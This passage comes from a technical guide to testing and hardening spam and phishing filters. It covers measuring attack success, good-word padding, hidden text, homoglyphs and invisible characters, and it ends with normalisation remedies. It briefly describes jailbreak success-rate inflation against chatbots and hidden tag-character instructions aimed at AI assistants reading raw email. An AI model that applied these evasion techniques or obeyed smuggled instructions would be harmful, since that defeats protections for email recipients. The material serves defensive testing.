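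The number of tries is another budget. Suppose that 5% of the disguised variants of a phishing message pass, and that each variant has this chance independently of the others. The filter catches all of 20 variants with a probability of $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so the attacker gets at least one through 64% of the time. For a chance $p$ per try and $K$ tries, the probability of at least one success is

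$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this can distort published results, using attacks that try to make chatbots answer harmful requests. One paper they examined reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one. But the new method had 392 tries at each request, while the older one had a single try at the end of its search. Even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent one chatbot the requests undisguised, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random. It complied at least once with 83% of them. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 elaborate methods against the same chatbot, although the two studies judged success differently.

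Real tries against a filter are not independent. Variants of one phishing message usually share a link, and a filter that recognises the link will catch all 20 variants. Messages can also differ widely in how often they pass, even when the average pass rate is 5%. If one message in 20 passes in every variant and the others never pass, 20 tries with variants of the same message succeed 5% of the time, no better than one try. If half the messages have a 10% chance per variant and the other half have none, at least one of the 20 tries succeeds 44% of the time.

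Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of such differences in their chatbot experiments. As they made the answers more random, the average success rate of a single try stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose. More requests now had a small chance of success on each try instead of almost none, and that chance adds up over 49 tries.

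An attacker who sees which variants pass can make better ones, as Lowd and Meek's simulated adversary did, so later tries succeed more often than earlier ones. But the filter's owner may notice the failed attempts and block the sender. The formula accounts for neither effect, so it is safer to run the whole sequence of tries on each message and report both the share of messages for which at least one variant passed within the budget and the share of individual variants that passed.

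### Checking that the message survived

An altered text that has lost its meaning is a failed attack, even if the filter passes it. Counting such texts as successes can greatly inflate the attack success rate. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its decision. The programs attacked classifiers that sorted film and business reviews into positive and negative.

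Morris and colleagues drew 100 successful disguises at random for each combination of program and data set, and showed each one beside its original to ten paid judges. The judges rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. One failure changed the description of a film from a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

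The wording of the question affects such ratings. Earlier studies often asked how similar the two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until the judges agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. Each new word had to be a closer match to the old one and each altered text a closer match to its original, both by an automatic measure of similarity, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. The results on reviews were:

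| Data set | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, stricter limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

On two other data sets, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, success fell from about 95% to 7% and 15%.

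A strict automatic limit also rejects some good disguises, so the fall in success doesn't show that nearly all the original disguises had lost their meaning. The program swapped only single words, so other kinds of rewriting remain untested. Almost all of the fall comes from the limits on meaning. When Morris and colleagues dropped only the grammar check, success rose by less than two percentage points, whereas dropping only the limit on word similarity brought it back to between 53% and 87%. The grammar check's small effect makes the result easier to apply to spam filters, since few spammers worry about grammar.

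Loose limits had also misled people about which program was better. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. With equal limits, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often but used at least 40 times as many queries.

A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), tested whether people still understand altered texts correctly, which is closer to what a filter's owner needs to know. In the study, 378 people read a selection from over 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-swapping programs, and judged whether each was positive or negative. They misjudged 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks probably account for about 17 percentage points of the errors on altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead treat the whole 28.14% as cases where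 the attack changed the reader's understanding.

Readers were right only 55.4% of the time on texts from the two worst programs, little better than chance. On texts from four others, including TextFooler, they were right 84% to 88% of the time, which was not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals. So TextFooler's texts failed the test of preserved meaning in one study and passed the test of preserved class in the other. A tester should use the threat model's entry on what must survive to decide which of these the attacker needs. A phishing message, for example, can lose half its details and still work if the reader believes the request and clicks.

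The participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. This suspicion weakens a disguise only if it has to fool the reader. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegal copy of a document, know that someone has altered it, and don't mind. Both studies used English text, mostly reviews, in which a single word can reverse the verdict, so their percentages may not apply to phishing or abuse.

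Other studies of word-level attacks had similar results. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most of the attacks it compared fooled the classifiers, but often with unnatural language and without properly preserving the original class. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports the worst figures. Human assessors judged its altered texts alongside those of other teams and found that only 7% kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The automatic scores had not predicted this. The paper's team suspects that its program chose replacement words that fitted the sentence but had different, sometimes opposite, meanings. Its texts scored lowest of all in that assessment, so these figures show an extreme case rather than a typical one.

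Some testers do the check while building the test set. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) used human ratings of readability from 1 to 5 and discarded disguised sentences rated below 3. Wang and colleagues showed two people 572 disguised characters without any context, and the two identified the original character in 99.13% of their answers. Such checks are enough when only the form of the characters changes. They would not catch a fluent sentence whose meaning had been reversed by a program that substitutes synonyms, because judges need to see the original to notice the change.

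People are slow and expensive, so testers often let a program decide whether an attack succeeded. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the program accepts a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failures, the measured rate will on average be

$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the automatic judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on one system, but 90% and 30% on the other. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to justify an automatic judge. Before comparing two disguises, a tester should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each, and separately estimate the share of real successes it accepts ($t$) and the share of failures it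 accepts ($f$).

### What a test without misses proves

Suppose a tester draws 300 harmful messages at random and the filter catches every one. If the true false-negative rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. After $n$ trials without a miss, this upper bound is approximately $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. At the invented provider, which receives 20,000 harmful messages a day, a rate of 1% would still let 200 through. The trials must be independent. If variants of the same message tend to pass or fail together, testing 300 variants of ten messages may give little more information than ten trials.

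The bound covers only messages drawn in the same way as the sample, and an attacker doesn't draw at random. If one in 10,000 variants of a phishing message gets past the filter, the filter will catch every message in a test of 300 random variants 97% of the time, and the tester's claim of a miss rate below 1% will be correct. But an attacker who finds a variant that works can send it to every mailbox in the company, and the filter will miss every copy. To learn whether an attacker could find such a variant, a tester has to search for one in an adaptive test, using knowledge of the defence to design an attack against it.

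## Harmless words added and incriminating words hidden

An attacker who knows a linear filter can calculate the best disguise with simple arithmetic, without having to search for it. The filter adds up weights that are positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail, so a sender can lower the sum by adding harmless words or hiding incriminating ones. Because only the total matters, enough harmless words can offset the incriminating words in any sales pitch.

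### The best attack on a sum of weights

Let $x_i=1$ if word $i$ occurs in the message and $x_i=0$ if it does not. The score is

$$g(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+w_0$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$ and $w_0$, the bias, is a constant. The filter blocks the message if $g(x)\ge 0$.

Learning methods differ in how they choose the weights. In a naive Bayes filter, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail, so a word ten times as frequent in legitimate mail has a weight of about −2.3. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each class. Ten words copied from one recipe therefore count as ten separate pieces of evidence that the message is legitimate, even though such words tend to occur together. A maximum entropy filter (logistic regression) fits all the weights jointly to separate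 the two classes, but it also scores a message by adding up weights.

Adding word $i$ changes the score by $w_i$. Hiding it, for instance with a misspelling that a reader understands and the filter does not recognise, changes the score by $-w_i$. The attacker therefore gains only by adding words with negative weights and hiding words with positive ones. Each such change lowers the score by $|w_i|$, whatever else the attacker changes. It follows, as Biggio and colleagues point out, that the best attack with at most $n$ changes takes the words in decreasing order of $|w_i|$ and makes every helpful change until it has made $n$. The score is then

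$$g(x)-\sum_{i\in T_n}|w_i|$$

where $T_n$ is the set of the $n$ helpful changes with the largest $|w_i|$.

In an invented example, a filter has a bias of −1.0, and a spam message contains three words that affect its score: "loan" (+2.0), "guaranteed" (+1.5) and "offer" (+0.8). The attacker knows three harmless words with weights of −1.4, −1.1 and −0.6.

| Disguise | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
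| None | 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 3.3 | Blocked |
| Hide "loan" and "guaranteed" | 3.3 − 2.0 − 1.5 = −0.2 | Passes |
| Add all three harmless words | 3.3 − 1.4 − 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.2 | Blocked |
| Hide "loan", add the strongest harmless word | 3.3 − 2.0 − 1.4 = −0.1 | Passes |

An attacker who can hide words can evade the classifier with two changes. If the attacker can only add words, three changes are not enough, though one more harmless word with a weight of −0.3 would get the third version through. However, a message contains a limited number of incriminating words to hide, while the attacker can draw harmless words from the whole dictionary.

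### How many words it takes

A real spammer rarely knows the weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a second paper from 2005, Lowd and Meek measured how well a spammer can do by guessing and testing. They used the same set-up as in their work on reverse engineering, with Hotmail data, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. They scaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through.

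In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already put so many random words in their mail. Common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the list. Words that are much more frequent in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam worked far better. With the best such list for each filter, it took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. But the spammer would have needed some luck to pick the right list, because the one that worked best against each filter worked worst against the other.

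In active attacks, the spammer can send test messages. They first edit a message word by word until it sits right at the threshold. Then they add dictionary words to it one at a time, and any word that changes the class from spam to legitimate is a good word. A slower version of the attack also compares the good words with one another and keeps the strongest. These are the numbers of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of queries spent on finding them:

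| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, best list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The spammer can reuse the resulting list on every message, which can justify a large number of queries. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter. If the filter guards only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages might be too many.

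The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on undisguised mail, with 31% fewer false negatives, but did much worse against active attacks. Its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek let the attacker add up to 100 words to each message from a list of 1,000 good words, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam than before, and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less.

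Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew every weight in the model and could hide incriminating words as well as add harmless ones. They trained on the earlier half of the first 20,000 messages in TREC 2007, a public e-mail collection, and tested on the later half. They compared eight models, four using logistic regression and four using support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of each class. The four models of each type used 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words.

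Without an attack, the eight models performed almost identically, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, they all failed within 30 to 50 changes, but their performance fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed clearly ahead however many changes were made. Its large vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the SVM with the same 20,000 words did worse.

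Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, added a single good word to each spam message in Spambase, another public data set. This raised the average false-negative rate of a naive Bayes filter from 0.19 to 0.50 over 100 random splits of the data. The rate under attack varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

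In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) got all spam past a logistic regression filter by adding just four words per message. Biggio's attacker needed 30 to 50 changes, even though both studies used TREC 2007 data and both attackers knew every weight. One difference is that Biggio and colleagues required the filter to fail at every threshold with a false-positive rate up to 10%, which is harder to achieve. Another is that Fleshman and colleagues trained their filter with the lasso, a method that pushes most weights to zero. The filter then relies on only a few words, some of which probably get very large weights. A figure such as "50 words" therefore depends on the trained model and the criterion of success.

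### Padding that the reader never sees

A recipient who opens an advertisement followed by 150 unrelated words may well become suspicious or stop reading, which limits how much visible padding a spammer can use. But spammers can hide the padding with web code, for example by shrinking it to nothing or moving it off the screen. They can then add any number of words with little risk of putting the recipient off.

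The e-mail security company Barracuda describes a current campaign of this kind in *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026). It detected more than a million of these phishing messages between April and mid-July 2026. Recipients saw an urgent notice about expiring reward points or gift cards. The messages also contained invisible stories, small talk and project notes, full of harmless words such as "puppy", "rhythm" and "book" to offset "rewards", "expires" and "card" in the filter. The senders hid this padding in several ways at once, so that it stayed invisible if one of them failed. Barracuda also describes messages with invisible text in the middle of incriminating phrases, so that a filter looking for the exact phrase misses it.

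Lowd and Meek considered detecting good word attacks by looking for lists of unrelated words. They expected this to fail, because a spammer could copy paragraphs rich in good words from the internet or have a language model write sentences around such words. According to Barracuda, attackers now use generative AI to write different padding for every message at almost no cost.

Barracuda's count shows that the method is common. It is weak evidence of how well the method works, because it covers messages that Barracuda caught, and the company gives no miss rate for its own or anyone else's filter. Barracuda also sells protection against the attack.

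Language models are also vulnerable if they receive a message's raw code, because much of that code is text that the recipient never sees. *Too salty to handle*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, gives two examples with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Adding a little invisible text to a phishing message about an expiring password changed the model's description of it from "neutral" to "positive". The model's answer to a different question about the message changed from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". Both examples are hand-picked, and neither directly tests whether the model identifies the message as phishing. Cisco Talos also found invisible French words in an English phishing message, which made a mail provider's software record the wrong language. A filter that applies different rules to each language could then use the wrong ones.

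The direct remedy is to remove invisible text before the classifier computes its score, much as Graham-Cumming advised in 2003. The classifier can also use the presence of such text as a feature, but that alone is a poor reason to block a message. In mail that customers had reclassified in August 2025, Cisco Talos found hidden content much more often in spam than in legitimate messages. But legitimate marketing mail also contains invisible tracking images, and many legitimate messages carry separate layouts for phones and computers and display only one. Removing hidden content does little harm to these senders, while blocking their messages would add false positives.

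The hard part is working out what the recipient can see. A program that looks for known hiding tricks will miss a new one, and the attackers Barracuda describes combine several. It should be more reliable to display the message as a mail program would and read the text from the result, though this takes more computing time.

None of this helps against sentences that the recipient can see. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) conclude that BERT and GPT-2, two early and fairly small language models, are susceptible to added words, even though they take account of word order and context, which a sum of weights does not. Tang and Li trained both models further on three collections of e-mails and text messages. They then attacked an SVM, a different and much simpler classifier, to find words that lowered its spam score and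 occurred only in legitimate mail. They added these words to spam at various positions, either bare or worked into sentences, and tested the language models on the result.

The result is difficult to apply to newer filters because the models are old and because both received at most the first 32 tokens of each message, or roughly two dozen words. An attacker who adds a sentence at the start of a long e-mail therefore pushes part of the sales pitch out of the input. The model may then miss the spam because it never received the incriminating words, rather than because the harmless words outweighed them. Anyone who repeats the test should give the model the whole message.

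### More even weights

If no weight exceeds $c$ in size, then $n$ changes lower the score by at most $nc$, and an attacker needs at least $g(x)/c$ changes to get a message through. On Lowd and Meek's scale, where the median blocked spam has a margin of 1, the strongest good word against naive Bayes had a weight of −0.13, so the attacker had to add at least eight words. The strongest good word against maximum entropy had a weight of −0.63, so two words could have been enough. A designer can therefore force the attacker to make more changes by preventing any word from getting a very large weight.

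Most training methods include a penalty on large weights, and the designer can increase it. Lowd and Meek retrained their maximum entropy filter with a much stronger penalty. Each attack then required 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but the filter remained easier to attack than naive Bayes. They thought an even stronger penalty might help but would reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

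Other attempts have had mixed results. Fleshman and colleagues credit Kołcz and Teo (2009) with a method that keeps weights as even as possible during training, and report that Grosse's group found a similar idea ineffective against malware. They also cite an Android malware detector by Demontis and colleagues, an SVM designed to be secure. Its detection rate fell from 95% to 60% when a fully informed attacker could add features but not remove any. That is a serious loss, but many undefended classifiers drop to nearly zero in such tests.

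Demontis and colleagues concluded that sparsity, the use of few features, conflicts with security. This fits the four-word attack on the lasso filter. Designers like sparse filters for their speed and ease of inspection, but should check the size of the largest weights before deploying one.

### Judging the parts of a message separately

Harmless words can outvote a sales pitch only if the filter counts them together. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, divided each message into parts and treated it as spam if at least one part was spam. If $p_j$ is the probability that part $j$ is spam, the probability for the whole message is

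$$P=1-\prod_j(1-p_j)$$

Suppose the sales pitch alone has a probability of 0.95 and the padding 0.02. The message then gets $1-0.05\times0.98=0.951$. The padding cannot bring the result below 0.95, however harmless it looks.

This works only if the program can separate the pitch from the padding, and neither is labeled. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of splitting the message. The simplest cuts it in half, on the assumption that spammers put their padding at the beginning or the end. Another sorts the words, regardless of position, into three groups by their frequencies in the training mail: typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail, and neutral. The other two compare the message with an average spam and an average legitimate message.

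They tested these on 36,674 messages from the TREC 2006 collection, in order of arrival, always training on one batch and testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in each test batch. The filters used only 500 words as features, and about 10% of the added words were among them, so 500 added words changed about 50 features. The false-negative rates over all spam, padded and unpadded, were:

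| Filter | No padding | 500 words added to half of the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 1.6% | 50.0% |
| SVM | 1.6% | 46.9% |
| Logistic regression | 1.4% | 43.3% |
| Message cut in half | 2.8% | 32.7% |
| Words sorted into three groups | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| Split by projection onto the averages | 6.2% | 39.3% |
| Split by subtraction of the averages | 2.6% | 43.5% |

Half of the spam had no padding, so a rate near 50% may mean that nearly all the padded messages passed. The increases are probably a little too large, because Jorgensen and colleagues reset each threshold after the attack so that 90% of the flagged messages would still be spam.

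Sorting the words into groups worked best, even without padded messages in the training data. However, it missed more than twice as much undisguised spam as logistic regression (first column). By area under the ROC curve, logistic regression was better with up to 30 added words and sorting was better with 40 or more, so the choice depends on how much padding the owner expects.

A spammer can easily defeat a defense that cuts the message in half, either by adding so much text that harmless words dominate both halves or by spreading the harmless words through the whole message. When Jorgensen and colleagues spread 500 words this way, the false-negative rate rose from 32.7% to 49.4%. Spreading the words did not affect sorting by word type, which does not depend on position.

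An attacker who knew every good word in the filter's vocabulary did more damage. When Jorgensen and colleagues added all of those words to every spam message, the three ordinary filters caught 3% to 6% of the spam. The sorting filter still caught 74%, but more than a fifth of the messages it flagged were legitimate. The researchers consider all the filters defeated in practice under this attack, although they doubt that a real spammer could know so much.

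They also tested a filter that checks whether a message compresses better with a model of spam or a model of legitimate mail. By default it used only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, and good words at the end harmed it less than they harmed the other filters. This was partly because the cut-off removed the padding from long messages. When the filter received 10,000 bytes, its false-negative rate under the heaviest padding rose to 37%. A short cut-off is a poor defence because a spammer can put the padding first.

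### Scores that no added word can lower

Jorgensen and colleagues also tried discarding the neutral and harmless words altogether. Good words then had no effect at all, but the filter never caught more than 76% of the spam. Fleshman and colleagues developed this idea into a training method. They require every weight to be zero or positive, so that the filter blocks a message if

$$\sum_i w_i x_i\ge |b|,\qquad w_i\ge 0$$

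where $b$ is a negative bias. Adding a word can raise the sum or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Legitimate mail still matters in training, because it helps to determine how much incriminating evidence a message needs before the filter blocks it.

The method is easy to implement. After each training step, the program sets any negative weight to zero. It also works for neural networks if the same rule applies in every layer and the values passed between layers cannot become negative. Fleshman and colleagues compared ordinary and non-negative models on spam and on Windows malware, with an attacker who knew everything about the model but could only add content:

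| Task and attack | Ordinary: misses without attack | Ordinary: evasion under attack | Non-negative: misses without attack | Non-negative: evasion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (TREC 2006), 7 words added | 0.7% | 100% | 18.0% | 0% |
| Spam (TREC 2007), 4 words added | 0.1% | 100% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Malware, linear model, 41 byte sequences added | 1.3% | 100% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Malware, neural network, unused section added | 2.8% | 95.4% | 11.2% | 0.6% |

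The linear malware model counts six-byte sequences in a program file, much as a spam filter counts words. The neural network, MalConv, takes the file's raw bytes as input. In both cases, the attacker added an unused section to the file and filled it with content typical of harmless software. The program still worked as before.

The 0.6% should have been zero, and Fleshman and colleagues traced the cause to padding. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special symbol. Malicious files in the training data were probably shorter on average, so the network had learned to treat the symbol as slight evidence of malware. Adding a section to a file, even one of random bytes, replaced some of these symbols and so removed some of that evidence. The remedy is to force the symbol's value to zero in training.

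The same problem can arise wherever adding content can lower the value of a feature. If a filter uses the share of incriminating words in a message instead of their presence, padding lowers the share, and non-negative weights no longer guarantee that added words can't make the message look less suspicious. A limit on input length has a similar effect, because added text can push the incriminating part beyond the limit. A designer who relies on non-negative weights should check that adding content never lowers any feature.

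The non-negative model misses many more undisguised malicious files than the ordinary model, so whether to use it depends on how common the attack is. For the neural network, if attackers disguise a share $a$ of malicious files by padding them, the ordinary model misses a fraction of about $0.954a+0.028(1-a)$ of all malicious files, and the non-negative model misses about 0.112. The non-negative model misses fewer overall when $a$ is above about 9%.

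Fleshman and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy is acceptable because it consists mainly of missed malware, while security products mostly try to avoid false positives. That is fair for their malware models, but less so for their spam filter. If two-thirds of the TREC 2007 test messages were spam, as in the whole collection, the reported figures imply that the filter's false-positive rate rose from about 0.2% to about 7%. Few mail providers would accept this. Raising the threshold would reduce the false positives, but the filter would then miss more than 6% of undisguised spam.

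Fleshman and colleagues suggest keeping both models and switching to the non-negative one when there are signs of an attack. They did not test this, and an attacker would try to avoid giving any. A similar guarantee would be harder to build into a filter based on a language model such as BERT. Such a model has both positive and negative weights throughout, so an added sentence can raise or lower the score.

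Non-negative weights also do not stop an attacker from hiding incriminating content. If the invented filter kept its bias and three positive weights but gave every harmless word a weight of zero, padding could not lower the message's score below 3.3. Hiding "loan" and "guaranteed" would still lower it to −0.2. The spammer has to hide these words from the filter while keeping them recognisable to a reader, most simply by changing a few of their characters.

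## Disguised characters and how to undo them

Someone who reads "l0an" or "laon" in an advertisement still understands "loan", while a filter that adds up word weights has no weight for either spelling. Language models don't use such weights, but they do depend on a fixed vocabulary of tokens.

### How a tokeniser reads a word

A computer stores each character of text as a number called a code point, which the Unicode standard assigns. A font supplies the shape to draw for each code point. The Latin letter "a" is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it is U+0430. Most fonts draw the two alike, so a reader can't tell them apart, but to a program they are as different as "a" and "q". Characters that look alike but have different code points are called homoglyphs. Some other characters have no shape and only affect how their neighbours appear.

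Before a language model processes text containing these characters, a tokeniser cuts it into units from a fixed vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of common words and fragments. The tokeniser may well keep a common word such as "funding" whole, but it breaks rarer words into fragments. If it has no unit for a character, it substitutes an "unknown" marker or spells the character out in bytes. The model then looks up what it learned in training about each unit. A classifier trained on thousands of spam messages about funding has learned how the unit "funding" relates to spam. If an invisible character splits the word, the classifier may instead receive "fun", a rare symbol and "ding", and it has learned little about how those relate to spam.

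Creo's group found that replacing 10% of characters with homoglyphs changed the tokenisation 70% of the time (cited in Dilworth, 2026, *Hijacking Text Heritage*).

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that a model that reads fragments of words was more vulnerable to misspellings than one that reads whole words, even though most of a misspelled word is still there. They attacked models that sort film reviews into positive and negative by trying every permitted one-character edit until one changed the model's decision. The accuracy of BERT, which reads fragments, fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, below that of a simpler whole-word model, which fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. The whole-word model treats nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, whereas BERT receives a different input for each, which gives the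 attacker more variants to try.

The edits left the first and last letters of each word in place, because people can usually read a word whose inner letters are jumbled. The sentiment was still clear in 48 of 50 reviews checked after they had fooled a model.

Whether disguised text evades a classifier depends heavily on how the attacker searches for changes that work. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) applied a preset series of changes to a few spam text messages, such as misspellings ("netw0rk cust0mer"), extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. None of the messages got past a classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A tester who tries only a few arbitrary misspellings can easily conclude that a classifier is safe when it isn't.

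### One invisible character in "funding"

In September 2026, Microsoft published an account of a phishing campaign built on a single invisible character. Its researchers found the campaign while looking for e-mails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Attackers can write such instructions in tag characters, a block of code points that contains invisible copies of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. The block was originally meant for labeling the language of a text, but it is now rarely used for that. A person can't see the message, but an assistant that receives the raw text can decode it. The researchers had written a search rule, or signature, to find mail that used this trick, which is known as ASCII smuggling.

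On Sunday 8 February 2026 the signature matched about 21,000 messages, and on Monday it matched more than 1.3 million, a sixtyfold rise that lower email volume on Sundays can't explain. The messages that Microsoft sampled offered business loans and lines of credit, and contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put an invisible tag character inside words such as "funding", which became `fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding` but still looked like an ordinary word to the recipient.

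The campaign almost stopped at weekends. In the first weeks, weekday volumes ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million messages, peaking on 26 February. They had fallen by about 80% by late March, and the heavy use of tag characters ended after 15 May. About 96% of the matches came from finance-themed sender domains, whose names combined a few words such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". The senders used 148 of these domains on the first day. They relayed most of this mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, which made their reputation harder to judge. The wider campaign began before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them.

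The inserted character defeats any rule that searches for the exact string "funding". Microsoft thinks the attackers had more to gain from the character's effect on tokenisers, because most modern filters rely on machine learning.

Microsoft says that the layers of its filter that did not depend on the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. This is Microsoft's report on its own product, and nobody else has checked the figure. If the share was the same on the peak day, up to 23,700 messages got past those layers, though a rule against tag characters may have caught some of them. The figure is also weak evidence of how well the disguise works against a text classifier, because the layers include checks on senders and links as well as machine learning. Microsoft would have had to run the same messages through its classifier with and without the tag characters to measure that. ActiveCampaign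 says it ran this test on its own moderation system and got the same verdicts both times, but it published no figures.

### Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions

Spammers used invisible characters before language models became common. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed them in 2018, after finding them in sextortion scams (threats to publish intimate material unless the victim pays). *Fall of Giants* (2021) mentions phishers who put them inside web addresses, also in 2018, and lists 24 zero-width characters.

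Boucher and colleagues tested four kinds of disguise on language-processing systems: invisible characters, homoglyphs, control characters that make text display in a different order from the stored one, and extra letters followed by a backspace character that deletes them from the display. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most damaging variants and recombines them, to find where to make the changes. One change was enough to reduce performance significantly, and three broke most of the models. A toxicity classifier's score for "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2% when they added five letters, each followed by a backspace. Every commercial system they tested was vulnerable to at least three of the attacks.

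These results are from 2021, but homoglyphs still work on classifiers that have no cleaning step. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026), Creanga and Dinu attacked a detector of machine-written English based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. When they replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, 13% of the machine-written texts passed as human. The share rose to 32% with 10% replaced and 41% with 20%, and stayed at 41% with 30%.

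The test covers only one detector, and it is a poor one that also flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts at its normal threshold. Perhaps it tends to label anything unusual as machine-written, which would explain why evasion stopped rising at 41%, but Creanga and Dinu did not test this. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a 30% success rate for the attack at the same threshold and do not explain the difference. The quick rise and plateau are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

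A disguise must also survive delivery. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent disguised text messages from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone, ten for each kind of change, delivery method and device. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact. Reordering failed because the messaging app corrupted the control character before sending. Testers should check delivery on each channel, since a disguise that works in a laboratory may be impossible to send.

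The same study found that training a model on misspelled spam helps against other misspellings but much less against homoglyphs. It recommends combining classifiers that use different tokenisers, because a disguise that gets past one may not get past another. Blocking a message if any classifier flagged it gave the best protection but also produced more false positives. If five classifiers each independently flag 0.5% of harmless messages, together they flag about 2.5%.

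### Cleaning the text in the right order

The direct remedy is to undo the disguise by converting different encodings and spellings into one standard form before the classifier reads the text. This is called normalisation. It should work on a copy, so that the recipient still gets the message as sent, and the training data must go through the same steps. The order of the steps matters because some disguises can be detected only after an earlier step has removed another disguise. The table traces an invented subject line that combines six disguises through these steps.

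| After this step | Text |
|---|---|
| As received | `Ｆast l&#111;⟨Cyrillic a⟩n⟨hidden: qz⟩ fun⟨tag⟩dnig` |
| Decode | `Ｆast lo⟨Cyrillic a⟩n⟨hidden: qz⟩ fun⟨tag⟩dnig` |
| Keep only what is displayed | `Ｆast lo⟨Cyrillic a⟩n fun⟨tag⟩dnig` |
| Apply compatibility forms | `Fast lo⟨Cyrillic a⟩n fun⟨tag⟩dnig` |
| Strip invisible characters | `Fast lo⟨Cyrillic a⟩n fundnig` |
| Map look-alikes | `Fast loan fundnig` |
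| Correct spelling | `Fast loan funding` |

Decoding turns every way of writing a character into the character itself. Web code allows an author to write "o" as `&#111;`, and e-mail has several encodings of its own. The filter should decode exactly as often as the recipient's mail program does. If it decodes once too often, a message that displays web code as text, such as a programmer's question, becomes one that contains working code. A tester can write the same message in every encoding the channel allows and check that the output is always identical. Browsers convert foreign letters in a web address into a plain-letter form called Punycode, but Boucher and colleagues point out that an address containing "google" in this form can stand for four unrelated Chinese characters, so it is safer to keep both the original and the Punycode form.

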